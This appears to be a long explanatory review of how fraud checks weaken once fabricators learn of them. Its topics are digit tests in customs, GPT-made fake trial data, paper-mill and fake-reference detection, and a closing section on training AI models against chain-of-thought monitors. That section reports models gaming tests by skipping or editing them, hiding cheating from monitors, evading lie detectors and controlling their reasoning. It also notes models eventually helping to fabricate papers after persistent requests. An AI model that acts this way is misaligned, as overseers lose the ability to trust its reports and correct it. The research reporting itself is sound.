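The new test is public as well. The researchers have posted their code online, along with the two operators' significands. They are also adding the test to WebAriadne, a web application for customs analysts that only authorised users can open, but this restriction does little to keep the method secret because anyone can download the code.

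The manipulated-Benford model assumes that the trader adapted only to the first-digit test. A trader who has read the new paper has a reason to pay attention to the later digits too. Kazemitabar (2021), in *Double-Crossing Benford's Law*, proved that someone can construct a list with a chosen size and average that still follows the law, and concluded that auditors should not rely on Benford tests alone. More tests that only compare significands with Benford's law would not help against such a list.

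The first-digit test is still worth running, because many fraudsters may know nothing about Benford's law. The new tests ignore the first digit by design, so they cannot replace the first-digit test. Barabesi and colleagues suggest combining the old and new tests to catch both naive and informed fabricators, but they leave the details to future research.

Customs declarations state the quantity and type of goods as well as their value, so an analyst can also calculate the price per unit and compare it with what other importers paid. WebAriadne includes statistical models for this purpose. Prices are harder for a trader to correct than digits. Traders who declare low values to save duty can change the digits to fit Benford's law and keep the whole saving, but they lose it if they raise the declared prices to a normal level.

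Price comparisons can also miss fraud, because genuine prices for the same type of goods can differ widely. The Italian importer's false declarations did not stand out in the price plots, although the trader's first digits were highly unusual. A trader who knows Benford's law might show the opposite pattern, with normal digits and unusual prices. An office that runs both checks has a chance of catching either trader.

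Nobody has shown that importers adapt to digit tests. Barabesi and colleagues argue that this is an obvious possibility now that Benford's law is so widely known, but two suspicious operators are not enough evidence that the behaviour is common or that publicity caused it. Customs offices could investigate with old records, because traders who filed declarations before the law became a well-known fraud check had little reason to design their numbers around it. If the combination of normal first digits and abnormal later ones has become more common since then among traders with a similar range of goods, that would be evidence that some have learned about the first-digit test.

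## Language models and paper mills as fabricators

The customs researchers worried about traders who know enough statistics to give invented values realistic digits. People without that knowledge can get some of it from language models. In November 2023, Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare published a demonstration in *JAMA Ophthalmology* in which they used OpenAI's GPT-4 to invent the results of a clinical trial.

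### An invented eye trial

The trial compared two kinds of corneal transplant for keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea. GPT-4 produced results for 160 men and 140 women that favored one operation, as the researchers had requested. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024), a real trial with 77 patients had found similar results for both operations for up to two years.

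The journal *Nature* asked the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine the records. They found that some patients had names that didn't fit their sex, too many had ages ending in 7 or 8, and eye test results from before the operation didn't correlate with those from afterwards. The ages show that a model can overuse different digits than people do. People in the lottery experiment by Mosimann and colleagues used 7 and 8 less than most other digits, so an investigator looking only for typical human preferences could have missed the pattern in the ages.

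Matthias Wjst obtained the file from the Italian researchers and found seven flaws with a simple script. He lists them in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, a post on his blog Science Surf. Besides the mismatched names and strange ages, he noticed that no value was missing, that some eyes appeared twice and that surgeons had operated at weekends, which is unusual for planned surgery. One measure of eyesight took only five values, and the second and third digits of two variables were unevenly distributed.

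Wjst disagreed with Wilkinson and Lu about one sign of fabrication. He would not expect a strong correlation between eyesight before and after a transplant, so its absence may not be suspicious. Records of real transplants could settle the question, and Wjst wrote that such data would have helped him.

Taloni and Wilkinson also drew different lessons from the demonstration. In Hanson's *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge*, Taloni warns that the team had used only one simple request, and that a fabricator who found a fault could ask the model to fix it. Wilkinson was less worried. He had asked people to generate other data sets with GPT, and every one he looked at was poor. He thought most fabricators had little skill and wouldn't know what to ask for. Whether Taloni was right to worry depends on how much a model's data improve once somebody points out the faults.

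### The same tests as guide and judge

In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets* (2025), Taloni, Coco and colleagues measured that improvement. In November 2024 they had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, produce 12 data sets for three fictional studies, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease. Wjst, a critic of the first data set, joined them and helped examine the new ones. The team ran 304 tests, about 25 for each data set, and the data failed 103 (34%). The table lists the main flaws.

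| Flaw in the first 12 data sets | Failed tests |
|---|---|
| Names that did not match the patient's sex | 12 |
| First visits at weekends | 12 |
| Almost no correlation between variables (below 0.1) | 12 |
| Wrongly calculated ages | 9 |
| Repetitive patterns in last digits | 7 |
| Distributions with a suspicious shape | 6 |
| Lack of uniformity | 4 |

Several of these problems have little to do with statistics. A clerk at an eye clinic would notice the Sunday visits in every study, and the wrong ages are simple arithmetic errors. The weak correlations are a deeper problem, and they also exposed some of the invented reaction times in the experiment by Hartgerink and colleagues.

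The researchers then built a customised version of the model. They based its detailed instructions on the results of the first examination, as Wjst explains in Science Surf's *Fighting AI with AI*. The customised model produced 12 new data sets, which failed only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%). Four of the 12 passed the whole examination as authentic.

Mismatched names, weekend visits and weak correlations caused 36 failures in the first round. The second round had only 14 failures of any kind, so the revision must have removed most of these flaws. The researchers still found suspiciously shaped distributions and other problems in some of the eight sets that didn't pass. One likely reason is that a realistic distribution depends on how a particular measurement varies among patients with a particular disease, which is harder to state than a rule about weekends.

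Genuine data would fail some tests too. If the tests were independent and each had a false-positive rate of 5%, 12 genuine data sets would fail about 15 of 304 tests, and about three of the 12 would pass every test. The comparison is rough, because genuine records should hardly ever fail a check of names or ages. But 14 failures would no longer be enough to identify these data sets as fake.

The experiment's main weakness is that the same tests guided the revision and graded it. It shows that a model can correct faults an expert has listed, but not that the new data were realistic in ways nobody had tested. Another examiner with different checks, or with real patients' records for comparison, might have caught all 12 sets. Taloni and colleagues would have needed a check that hadn't guided the revision to tell whether the data were more realistic or only fit the tests.

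Even so, this is the most direct evidence so far that a check becomes less effective once fabricators know about it. The psychologists whom Hartgerink and colleagues paid never learned which tests had caught them, but here the fabricator received the results and the failure rate fell by a factor of seven. Wilkinson's point still partly holds, because researchers with forensic training made the diagnosis. A fabricator without that training would have to get it from someone else.

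### Newer models and the relations between variables

Later models are better at following instructions, but an experiment from September 2026 suggests that they still have trouble with relations they haven't been given. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, were interested in legitimate uses of artificial data, such as preparing an analysis before the real records are available. From 1,000 real hospital records of hip-fracture patients, they calculated averages, spreads and ranges for the numerical variables, and shares for the others. They gave three models these figures, but no correlations, and asked each for 1,000 invented patients whose values fitted together plausibly.

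The next table shows how much the invented data differed from the real records. The first row covers nine numerical variables, and the other two cover the 36 correlations between them.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between means (in standard deviations) | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Average gap between correlations | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.105 |
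| Largest gap between correlations | 0.411 | 0.713 | 0.262 |

Two random samples of 1,000 real patients would typically differ by no more than about 0.04 on either of the first two measures. All three models' correlations were therefore two to three times as far off as chance would explain. Gemini's averages had the opposite fault of being much closer to the real ones than a second real sample's would be.

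A doctor might also question some combinations in the data. In GPT's data, 44 patients had an operation that no patient in the real sample had received for that type of fracture. In Claude's data, 24 patients had more therapy than would fit into their hospital stay, even under a generous limit.

The German interviewers who invented survey answers had similar difficulties. They matched most single answers well but missed the link between education and income. However, Momosaki and colleagues asked each model only once and gave it no feedback. They measured how closely the invented data resembled real data, and ran no fraud checks. An investigator would also need real hip-fracture records, which few journals have, to notice the wrong correlations. Mo and colleagues conclude that invented patient data still largely escape automated detection.

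A model can also refuse to help. Physicist Paul Ginsparg and Anthropic researcher Alexander Alemi, who was working in a personal capacity, tested 13 AI models on requests ranging from naive curiosity to blatant academic fraud. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports that GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked once. But when the supposed user continued the conversation with simple replies, every model eventually helped with at least some requests. Anthropic's Claude models resisted most. Refusals may deter casual users, but the data still needs to be checked.

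### How the signs of paper mills changed

Paper mills produce fake papers in bulk, so signs of reused material have often exposed them. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* summarizes earlier work on these signs. One is the "tortured phrase", an awkward rewording of a scientific term, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. The usual explanation is that somebody ran copied text through software that replaces words with synonyms, to hide the copying from plagiarism checks. If so, hiding the copying created a new sign of fraud, much as adding random numbers to the insurance file left a sign by removing the drivers' rounding.

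Paper mills have also reused or manipulated images, and investigators can expose a reused image by finding the earlier copy. Other suspect papers follow a shared template, with the same layout and nearly identical captions. Some describe experiments with the wrong gene sequences, an error that a specialist can find by looking up the sequences.

Language models and image generators could weaken fraud checks that look for repeated text or images. A model can word every paper differently, and a generated image has no earlier copy to find. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) cites a survey in which 250 scientists tried to tell real microscope images from generated ones. Their accuracy was between 40% and 51%, no better than guessing. This is one argument for having instruments sign data as they capture it.

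The signs of different methods overlap in time, and no study has followed the same mill before and after a check became known, so the evidence doesn't show that mills abandoned each method as soon as somebody exposed it. Tortured phrases are the most likely example of deliberate adaptation, because it is hard to see why anyone would replace standard terms with odd ones except to hide copying. Fluent text has a simpler explanation, since mills would want to use language models to write papers faster and more cheaply even if nobody were checking.

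### Ten per cent of cancer papers

The largest attempt to track the templates relied on BERT, an older language model that can learn to classify text. The researchers trained and tuned it on the titles and abstracts of cancer papers that journals had retracted as probable mill products, along with those of an equal number of presumably genuine papers. They tested it on 3,094 papers that image experts suspected and 3,100 others. It caught 87% of the suspect papers and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the rest. In a smaller test on papers held back from the original collection, it again caught 87% but wrongly flagged 4.4%.

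The model flagged 261,245 of about 2.65 million cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, or 9.9%. If its error rates were the same across the literature, about 7% to 10% of these papers would be from mills, depending on which false-positive rate is right. But the presumably genuine papers came mainly from four leading journals, Nordic countries and a list of highly cited Taiwanese work, so nobody knows how often the model flags an honest paper of ordinary quality.

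The model flagged 36% of papers from Chinese institutions and 2% of American ones, so it may partly be recognising a style of writing. The researchers take some comfort that it doesn't simply flag everything from China, since Chinese papers made up 90% of the mill papers it missed but only 47% of the papers in the tests. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the presumably genuine half of the tests contained few Chinese papers, so about 90% of the mill papers must have been Chinese. Chinese papers would therefore make up about 90% of the missed mill papers even if the model missed them at random.

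The number of flagged papers grew exponentially until it peaked in 2022, then fell slightly. The researchers offer three explanations. Publishers and investigators may have started to win against the paper mills, the mills may have switched to new templates when language models became widely available, or PubMed, the medical research database they took the papers from, may not yet have listed all the recent ones. A listing delay could reduce the number of flagged papers but would not by itself reduce their share of all listed papers.

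The first two explanations are difficult to separate because the model flags papers that resemble those journals have already retracted, and retractions often take years. It would flag fewer papers whether mills had changed their wording or closed. A test could use evidence other than the titles and abstracts the model uses. Earlier researchers had listed 873 cancer papers with suspect gene sequences or cell lines, and the model flagged about 72% of them. If it flagged a much smaller share of such papers from 2024, the wording would have changed while the other faults remained.

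Three journals are now testing the model on submitted manuscripts. Staff make the final decisions, and the journals don't tell authors when the model flags a paper, so that mills can't use the flags to adjust their templates. Zimmer and Bousquet reported that publishers keep their other screening methods quiet for the same reason. But mills can still learn from acceptances and rejections. They sometimes send the same manuscript to several journals at once, and they probably return to journals that have accepted their work.

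The researchers expect mills to react to methods like theirs, and describe a possible arms race. This forecast is reasonable, but the main evidence for it so far is publishers' statements that mills evade known checks, and publishers have not released data that would let outsiders test those statements.

### Invented references

Language models often invent references to papers that don't exist, with real researchers as authors and a believable title. This explains the rise in fabricated references better than fabricators adapting to fraud checks does. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, searched for such references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Their program compared each reference with the PubMed entry it was supposed to match, used a language model to set aside mismatches caused by careless formatting, and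 looked for the remaining titles in four large databases.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that researchers found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The researchers connect the steepest increase, in mid-2024, with the spread of AI writing tools.

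Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 references without knowing how the program had classified them. They judged that 91% of the references it had flagged as invented really were. They did not measure how many invented references it missed. The program could check only the 77% of references that had a PubMed number, and an invented reference may not have one, so the real number of invented references is probably higher than the program's count.

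The audit can't show why the invented references were there. Topaz and colleagues mention paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of language models. Careless use could account for many of them, since an honest author who used a model's draft without checking it would publish any references the model had invented. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders, and 35 of its 176 references (20%) were invented. The rate was 6% for depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

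Two other details are evidence against wholesale fabrication. The affected papers averaged only 1.4 invented references each, whereas a paper written entirely by a language model might contain many more. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* also reports that the rate of fake references was highest in review articles, which mostly summarise other people's research and often contain no new data to fabricate.

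The rising rate of invented references shows that more authors use language models and don't check the results. Fabricators adapting to a fraud check would include fewer invented references over time, because anyone can look a reference up. If journals verify references automatically when a paper arrives, as the researchers recommend, honest and dishonest authors will both have a reason to check them before submitting. Invented references would then become rare, and a paper without them would be no more trustworthy than before.

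### Invented tables

Checking a paper for invented references doesn't test its results. *TAB-AUDIT* is an attempt to recognise invented results from a paper's tables alone. Its developers had GPT-4o write 976 computer science papers about language-processing experiments that had never taken place, and compared them with 1,012 recent papers by people. Three doctoral students who tried to tell 25 invented tables from 25 real ones had an AUROC of only 0.66.

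The program uses a language model to measure how predictable each table is. The measure, called perplexity, is

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text before seeing it. If every digit in a table had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity of the numbers would be 10. The program calculates one value for the headings and labels and another for the numbers, and then compares them. Generated tables tended to have conventional headings but numbers that were unusual beside them. This is another case of matching the parts and missing the relation between them.

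Generated tables also repeated values more often than real ones, had more columns that rose or fell steadily, and used fewer decimal places. In real tables, neighbouring figures were more often linked by arithmetic, for example when one column gives the improvement over another.

The best version of the program, which combined all these signs, caught 93% of the GPT-4o papers and wrongly flagged about 5% of those written by people. But it caught only 22% of 197 papers from the newer GPT-5.2 at the same false-positive rate, and five other versions caught between 3% and 17%. The AUROC fell much less, from 0.987 to 0.883, so anyone looking only at AUROC would have thought the check still worked well.

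If 20 of every 1,000 papers in a field were invented and GPT-4o had written the fakes, the best version would flag about 19 of the fakes and 53 genuine papers. If GPT-5.2 had written the fakes, it would flag about 4 of them and the same 53 genuine papers.

The detector lost power because its developers had trained it on one model's mistakes, and GPT-5.2, a newer model, made different ones. Nobody had told GPT-5.2 about the detector or given it the results, so the loss wasn't due to adaptation. The developers did not test a fabricator who knew about the detector, and such a fabricator might have lowered its power further. Even if no fabricator knew about it, a check of this kind would need new training data for each generation of models.

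### Text that imitates an author

Commercial detectors of AI-written text handle newer models better, at least when the text is in the model's usual style. In a 2026 test, the research organisation Epoch AI gave three detectors 495 passages that people had written before 2022 and 594 passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models wrote half of their passages in response to a simple request and the other half in the style of a particular author. Each group was split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing.

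| Detector | Human text flagged | AI text missed, simple request | AI text missed, imitated style | AI text missed, imitated scientific style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

Imitation made the most difference in scientific writing, where each of the three detectors missed about a quarter of the passages or more. Pangram missed nearly half of the scientific passages by Gemini, though there were only 33 of them. Some of the misses were texts that Pangram or GPTZero labeled as mixed. Counting those as successes would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

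The models were imitating a person and had no feedback from the detectors, so this was only a mild test of deliberate evasion. Epoch AI found that one general change of style can weaken three detectors at once, but it did not test editing by hand, paraphrasing software, or evasion by somebody who had studied one of the detectors.

Even a perfect detector of AI text would be a poor fraud check. Many honest researchers use language models to improve their English, and the detector would flag their papers along with those from paper mills. It would also miss a paper whose author wrote the text without AI but used a language model to fabricate the patient data.

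## What happens when an AI model is trained against its monitor

Most of GPT-5.2's invented papers got past the table detector, although nobody had given the model the detector's results. Developers can feed such results back to a model many thousands of times during training by making its reward depend on whether a monitor raises a flag. OpenAI researchers tried this in a study published in March 2025.

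### A monitor that reads the reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, begins with the most capable model OpenAI was training at the time. For each task, the model had to add a feature to existing code, and it earned its reward if the code then passed a set of automatic tests. During training it found two ways to collect the reward without doing the work. One ended the session before all the tests had run, and the other made the program skip tests. Both worked on nearly every task, so training quickly made them common.

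The researchers used a weaker model, GPT-4o, to look for this kind of cheating. One monitor received only the monitored model's commands and final answers, while the other also received its chain of thought. Both tricks left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could find the real cases with a simple text search and compare each monitor's results with them.

| | Monitor sees actions only | Monitor also sees reasoning |
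|---|---|---|
| First trick caught | 40% | 93% |
| Second trick caught | 80% | 97% |
| Both tricks together | 60% | 95% |
| Flags confirmed by the text search | 81% | 77% |

The monitors looked for every kind of cheating, while the text search covered only these two, so the last row doesn't mean that about a fifth of the flags were false alarms. The reasoning helped the monitors so much because the model often wrote down what it was about to do. In one case it wrote that a proper solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" the function the tests examined.

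The monitor detected the second trick before OpenAI's staff did, and it found rarer cheats that worked on only one task. The researchers don't know how many cheats it missed, because they could measure its success only on two tricks that were easy to find afterwards.

### Putting the monitor into the reward

In the next experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced model on tasks that let it edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. They counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed every test but failed at least one after they restored the originals. This was a held-out check, meaning its result never affected the reward.

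The first model, a control, was trained only to pass the tests. It cheated more and more often, and its reasoning openly described the cheating. Halfway through training, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost every case.

A second model earned a reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor didn't flag it. It solved more tasks properly than the control model throughout training, and it cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of the cheating. In a typical case, the model discussed sensible ways to fix the code in its reasoning, then changed a test instead.

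The researchers also used the monitor as a filter instead of a reward. They let each model make up to 32 attempts at a task and accepted the first one that the monitor didn't flag. Early in training, the model trained against the monitor produced more proper solutions than the control model and no more cheats. About a quarter of the way through, the share of its accepted attempts that were cheats began to rise quickly. That share stayed low for the control model, because its training had never rewarded hiding cheating from the monitor. The drawback of the filter was that, midway through training, the monitor often flagged all 32 of the control model's attempts.

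Developers would usually find it hard to take the early benefit and stop before the harm begins. Baker and colleagues point out that they could see the turning point only because they had the restored tests. Most tasks have no such check, and the number of flags falls in the same way whether a model has become honest or has stopped showing its intentions. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) makes this point in its title.

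Hiding was unusually easy in this experiment because the cheats were simple and the monitor read only the model's reasoning. A monitor that also read the model's actions would have caught cheats such as editing a test. More complicated cheats may be hard to carry out without working through them in writing, but the researchers expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more without written reasoning.

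### Why training can favour hidden misconduct

An invented example shows how the same pressure can first help and then harm. Suppose a model makes three kinds of attempt at a task. Half are open cheating, which the monitor always flags, so they earn no reward. Another 49% are honest work, which passes the tests 30% of the time. The last 1% are cheats that happen not to show in the reasoning, and these pass 95% of the time. In each round of training, the developer keeps the attempts that earned a reward and trains the model to produce each kind in the same proportion as in the kept set.

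| | Honest work | Open cheating | Hidden cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| After round 1 | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| After round 2 | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| After round 3 | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| After round 4 | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| After round 5 | 13% | 0% | 87% |

After one round, cheating has fallen from 51% of attempts to 6%. But hidden cheating earns the same reward as honest work when it succeeds, and training reinforces whichever succeeds more often. Hidden cheating succeeds about three times as often, so the ratio of hidden cheating to honest work roughly triples every round. The monitor raises no flags from the first round on, and its readings after rounds 1 and 5 are identical.

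Two changes would reverse the outcome. If honest work passed the tests as often as cheating did, it would keep its share. If the monitor also caught 70% of the less visible cheats, they would earn a reward only 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% of the time, slightly less often than honest work, so training would favor honest work. The result therefore depends on how well the model can do the real task and how much the monitor catches. In actual training, a model also gets better at honest work, as Baker and colleagues' model did, and can find new ways to cheat.

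The problem in the example starts with a conflict between two rewards. The tests reward cheating, and the monitor penalises only the reasoning that mentions it. According to *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) classify training methods by whether the reward for the result and the reward for the reasoning agree, conflict or are unrelated. Their experiments with conflicting rewards also produced reasoning that no longer matched what the model did.

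### Conditions that favoured honesty

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, investigated when training with a lie detector makes a model honest. Their detector applied a simple statistical formula to the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an answer, rather than to the model's words. The formula was fitted to answers already known to be true or false.

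The dataset contains about 65,000 invented conversations in which an assistant knows an awkward fact and somebody asks about it. In one, an entertainment app's assistant knows that the app recently recommended unsuitable content to children, and a finance chief asks it whether anything unusual has happened. Each conversation comes with a truthful answer and a deceptive one.

Simulated raters then compared the answers. Ordinary raters preferred a lie they didn't notice, but the detector could alert them to it. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, so the model could still score higher by evading the detector than by telling the truth.

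If the detector caught a share d of all lies at random, the average lie would earn

2 × (1 − d) − 1 × d = 2 − 3d

which is less than the 1 point for the truth as soon as d exceeds one third. In the experiments, honesty required a much better detector. When the model produced its own answers during training and learned from their scores, more than 85% of its final answers were deceptive if the detector had caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. The likely reason is that lies don't escape at random. A model that tries many answers can find the kinds of lie the detector misses and tell only those, and the detector's average success then means little.

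| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Model learns from its own answers | 95% | 8% |
| Model learns from its own answers | 57% | 93% |
| Model learns from a fixed set of answers | 82% | 15% |

Less exploration is a second condition for honesty, as the last row shows. A model that learns only from a fixed set of answers cannot try variations to see which ones score well. When models were trained this way, fewer than 25% of the answers were deceptive at any realistic level of detection.

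The third condition is a strong tie to an honest model. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the trained model's answers drift away from those of a reference model:

reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, the model gave undetected lies about 90% of the time with a small β, while a large β reduced deception to nearly zero. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less.

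The detector caught about 68% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at a rate of 1%. A developer who wanted to save raters' time by allowing one false alarm per thousand honest answers instead of ten could therefore move the training from the honest range into the deceptive one.

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, training on a fixed set of answers, and tying the model strongly to a trusted one. They also advise keeping a separate detector out of training to check whether the model has adapted. They tested only one collection of conversations and models with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), all of which had already had some honesty training. They note that developers of large reasoning models are using smaller and smaller values of β, which weakens the tie to the trusted model, and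 that a more capable model might need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

In the Obfuscation Atlas, a 2026 study, Taufeeque and colleagues varied both β and the size of the penalty for triggering a detector. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* reports that some combinations produced honest models and others produced obfuscation, so here too, training against a detector did not always lead to hiding.

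Another approach is to reward the model for informative reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes a reward for the mutual information between the reasoning and the output. This measures how much easier the output is to predict for somebody who has read the reasoning as well as the task:

I = (uncertainty about the output given the task) − (uncertainty given the task and the reasoning)

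The mutual information between a model's reasoning and its behavior is zero if the reasoning reveals nothing about what the model will do. In experiments with rewards for the task and for passing the monitor, the model learned to cheat and hide it. After the researchers added a reward for mutual information, cheating never appeared on a set of mathematics problems and became much rarer in formal proof-writing tasks. This makes sense because a cheat that shows in the reasoning loses the monitor's reward and one that doesn't show loses the information reward, so only honest work can earn all three. However, once the model was rewarded for mutual information, that measure no longer tracked the monitor's accuracy, so developers who use it in training would need another way to test whether the reasoning is still useful.

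The damage may also be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* starts from a small model that researchers had deliberately trained to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. Further training with an information reward reduced the cheating and raised the share of correct programs from 11.2% to 48.6%, as measured by tests the model never saw. The paper's explanation is that the original model could already solve many of the problems honestly, and the new training shifted it back towards those solutions. If so, the training would help less on tasks a model can't solve honestly.

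### Measuring whether reasoning can be monitored

To notice obfuscation, developers need to measure how much a monitor can learn from the reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. They score it as

power × (1 − false-positive rate)

A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1. Simple accuracy would be misleading, because models differ in how often they misbehave. If a model cheats in 90% of attempts, a monitor that flags everything is right 90% of the time but scores 0 on this measure.

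OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the study, which has 13 evaluations of three types. Some add something to a question, such as a hint about the answer, and test whether a monitor can tell that the hint influenced the model. Others use problems with only a few known solution methods and test whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. The third type uses situations in which the model's behaviour is certain. For example, if a programming task is impossible and the model's code still passes the tests, the model must have cheated.

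Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, so developers can often improve monitorability by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, though this takes more computing and gives slightly weaker results.

The researchers also trained two models to obfuscate, to check whether their evaluations would detect it. They rewarded one for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, and its score fell sharply, mostly because it wrote much less. They penalised the other for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking. Its overall score hardly changed, with a small decline on only one of the 13 evaluations. Guan and colleagues suspect that the topics came up too rarely in training for the penalty to have much effect. Even so, a narrow penalty could change what a model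 writes about one subject without changing its average score.

Two of OpenAI's largest training runs gave more reassuring results. Monitorability rose early in both and then stayed roughly level, apart from a dip midway through one. OpenAI didn't deliberately reward or penalise the content of the reasoning in either run, so the results reflect ordinary training. Two runs are a small sample, and all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may understand other OpenAI models unusually well.

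Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the data sets in April 2026 (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Outsiders can now repeat the measurements, but the tests may end up in future models' training data.

A monitor also has to recognise misconduct that nobody described to it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test on real records of misbehaviour by OpenAI's programming agents. The monitor classed 97.6% of the serious cases as serious. When the researchers removed each case's type of misconduct from the monitor's instructions, it still rated 95% of the cases at the second-lowest of four levels of concern or higher, but it rated fewer than half as serious. OpenAI's staff mainly read the cases rated serious, so people might never have seen many new kinds of misconduct.

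### Reasoning that becomes uninformative without a monitor

Drori and colleagues (2025) found that training only on a model's outputs can also change its chain of thought, and they proposed two mechanisms. First, the same network writes both, so a model that learns to avoid certain statements in its answers may avoid them in its reasoning too. Second, the reasoning influences the answer, so if frank reasoning tends to lead to answers that score badly, training makes frank reasoning rarer, even though the scorer never reads it. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* cites later work in which this kind of obfuscation carried over to other tasks.

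A monitor can become less accurate even when the model is rewarded only for the task. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* describes experiments with mathematics problems and formal proofs in which the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply while the model earned rewards only for passing the task's checks. Accuracy dropped faster and further when the monitor was added to the reward.

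*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports similar results for models trained with rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour. The best monitorability score in any experiment was 0.34, not far above the 0.25 expected from random guessing. Most errors were cheats the monitor missed. Replacing a weak monitor with a much newer one raised scores by only about 0.1 on average. In programming tasks, the monitor did well when a model's reasoning stayed detailed enough to include a draft of the solution, and badly when the reasoning shrank to a few empty phrases.

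These results suggest that a monitor might miss cheating even when the model isn't hiding it. A cheat that has become routine may need no reasoning, much as an experienced typist doesn't think about individual keys. Removing the monitor from the reward would fix the hiding, but the monitor would still miss cheats that need no reasoning.

### Models that can control what they write

A model could also evade a monitor deliberately, but only if it can control its own reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, tested this with more than 13,000 tasks. Each combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it entirely in lower case or avoiding certain words. Thirteen models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that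 they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it.

Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning. Control declined with longer reasoning and with more training by reward, and in one small model it fell more than tenfold during training. Telling the models they were being monitored increased their control slightly. The test measures obedience to harmless instructions, so it is only an indirect guide to whether a model with something to hide could keep it out of its reasoning. The researchers added that even a model with no such control could become hard to monitor if developers trained directly on its reasoning.

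In April 2026, GPT-5.5 was still about as easy to monitor as earlier models in its series. That September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", as quoted by Gizmodo. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that Astra scored lower on monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

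Forkast reports that Astra also had more control over its reasoning, following instructions about it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. The reassuring result from March therefore no longer holds for OpenAI's newer models.

The less readable reasoning may have had nothing to do with training against a monitor. Forkast attributes it to recurrent depth, a design in which the network processes information repeatedly before it writes anything. More of the work then happens outside the text, where readers can't follow it. OpenAI still relies on monitoring, and has extended it to all outside use of Astra that involves tools.

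### Reasoning that developers rewarded by accident

Baker and colleagues concluded that developers of advanced models should avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought and accept the drawbacks, which they call a monitorability tax. Companies have reasons to apply such pressure. Shorter reasoning is cheaper, and reasoning shown to users has to follow the same rules as the answers. Baker and colleagues suggest that a separate model could summarise the reasoning for users, so that the reasoning itself wouldn't have to follow those rules. They warn that even this isn't entirely safe, because if users choose between answers partly based on the summaries, their choices put indirect pressure on the reasoning.

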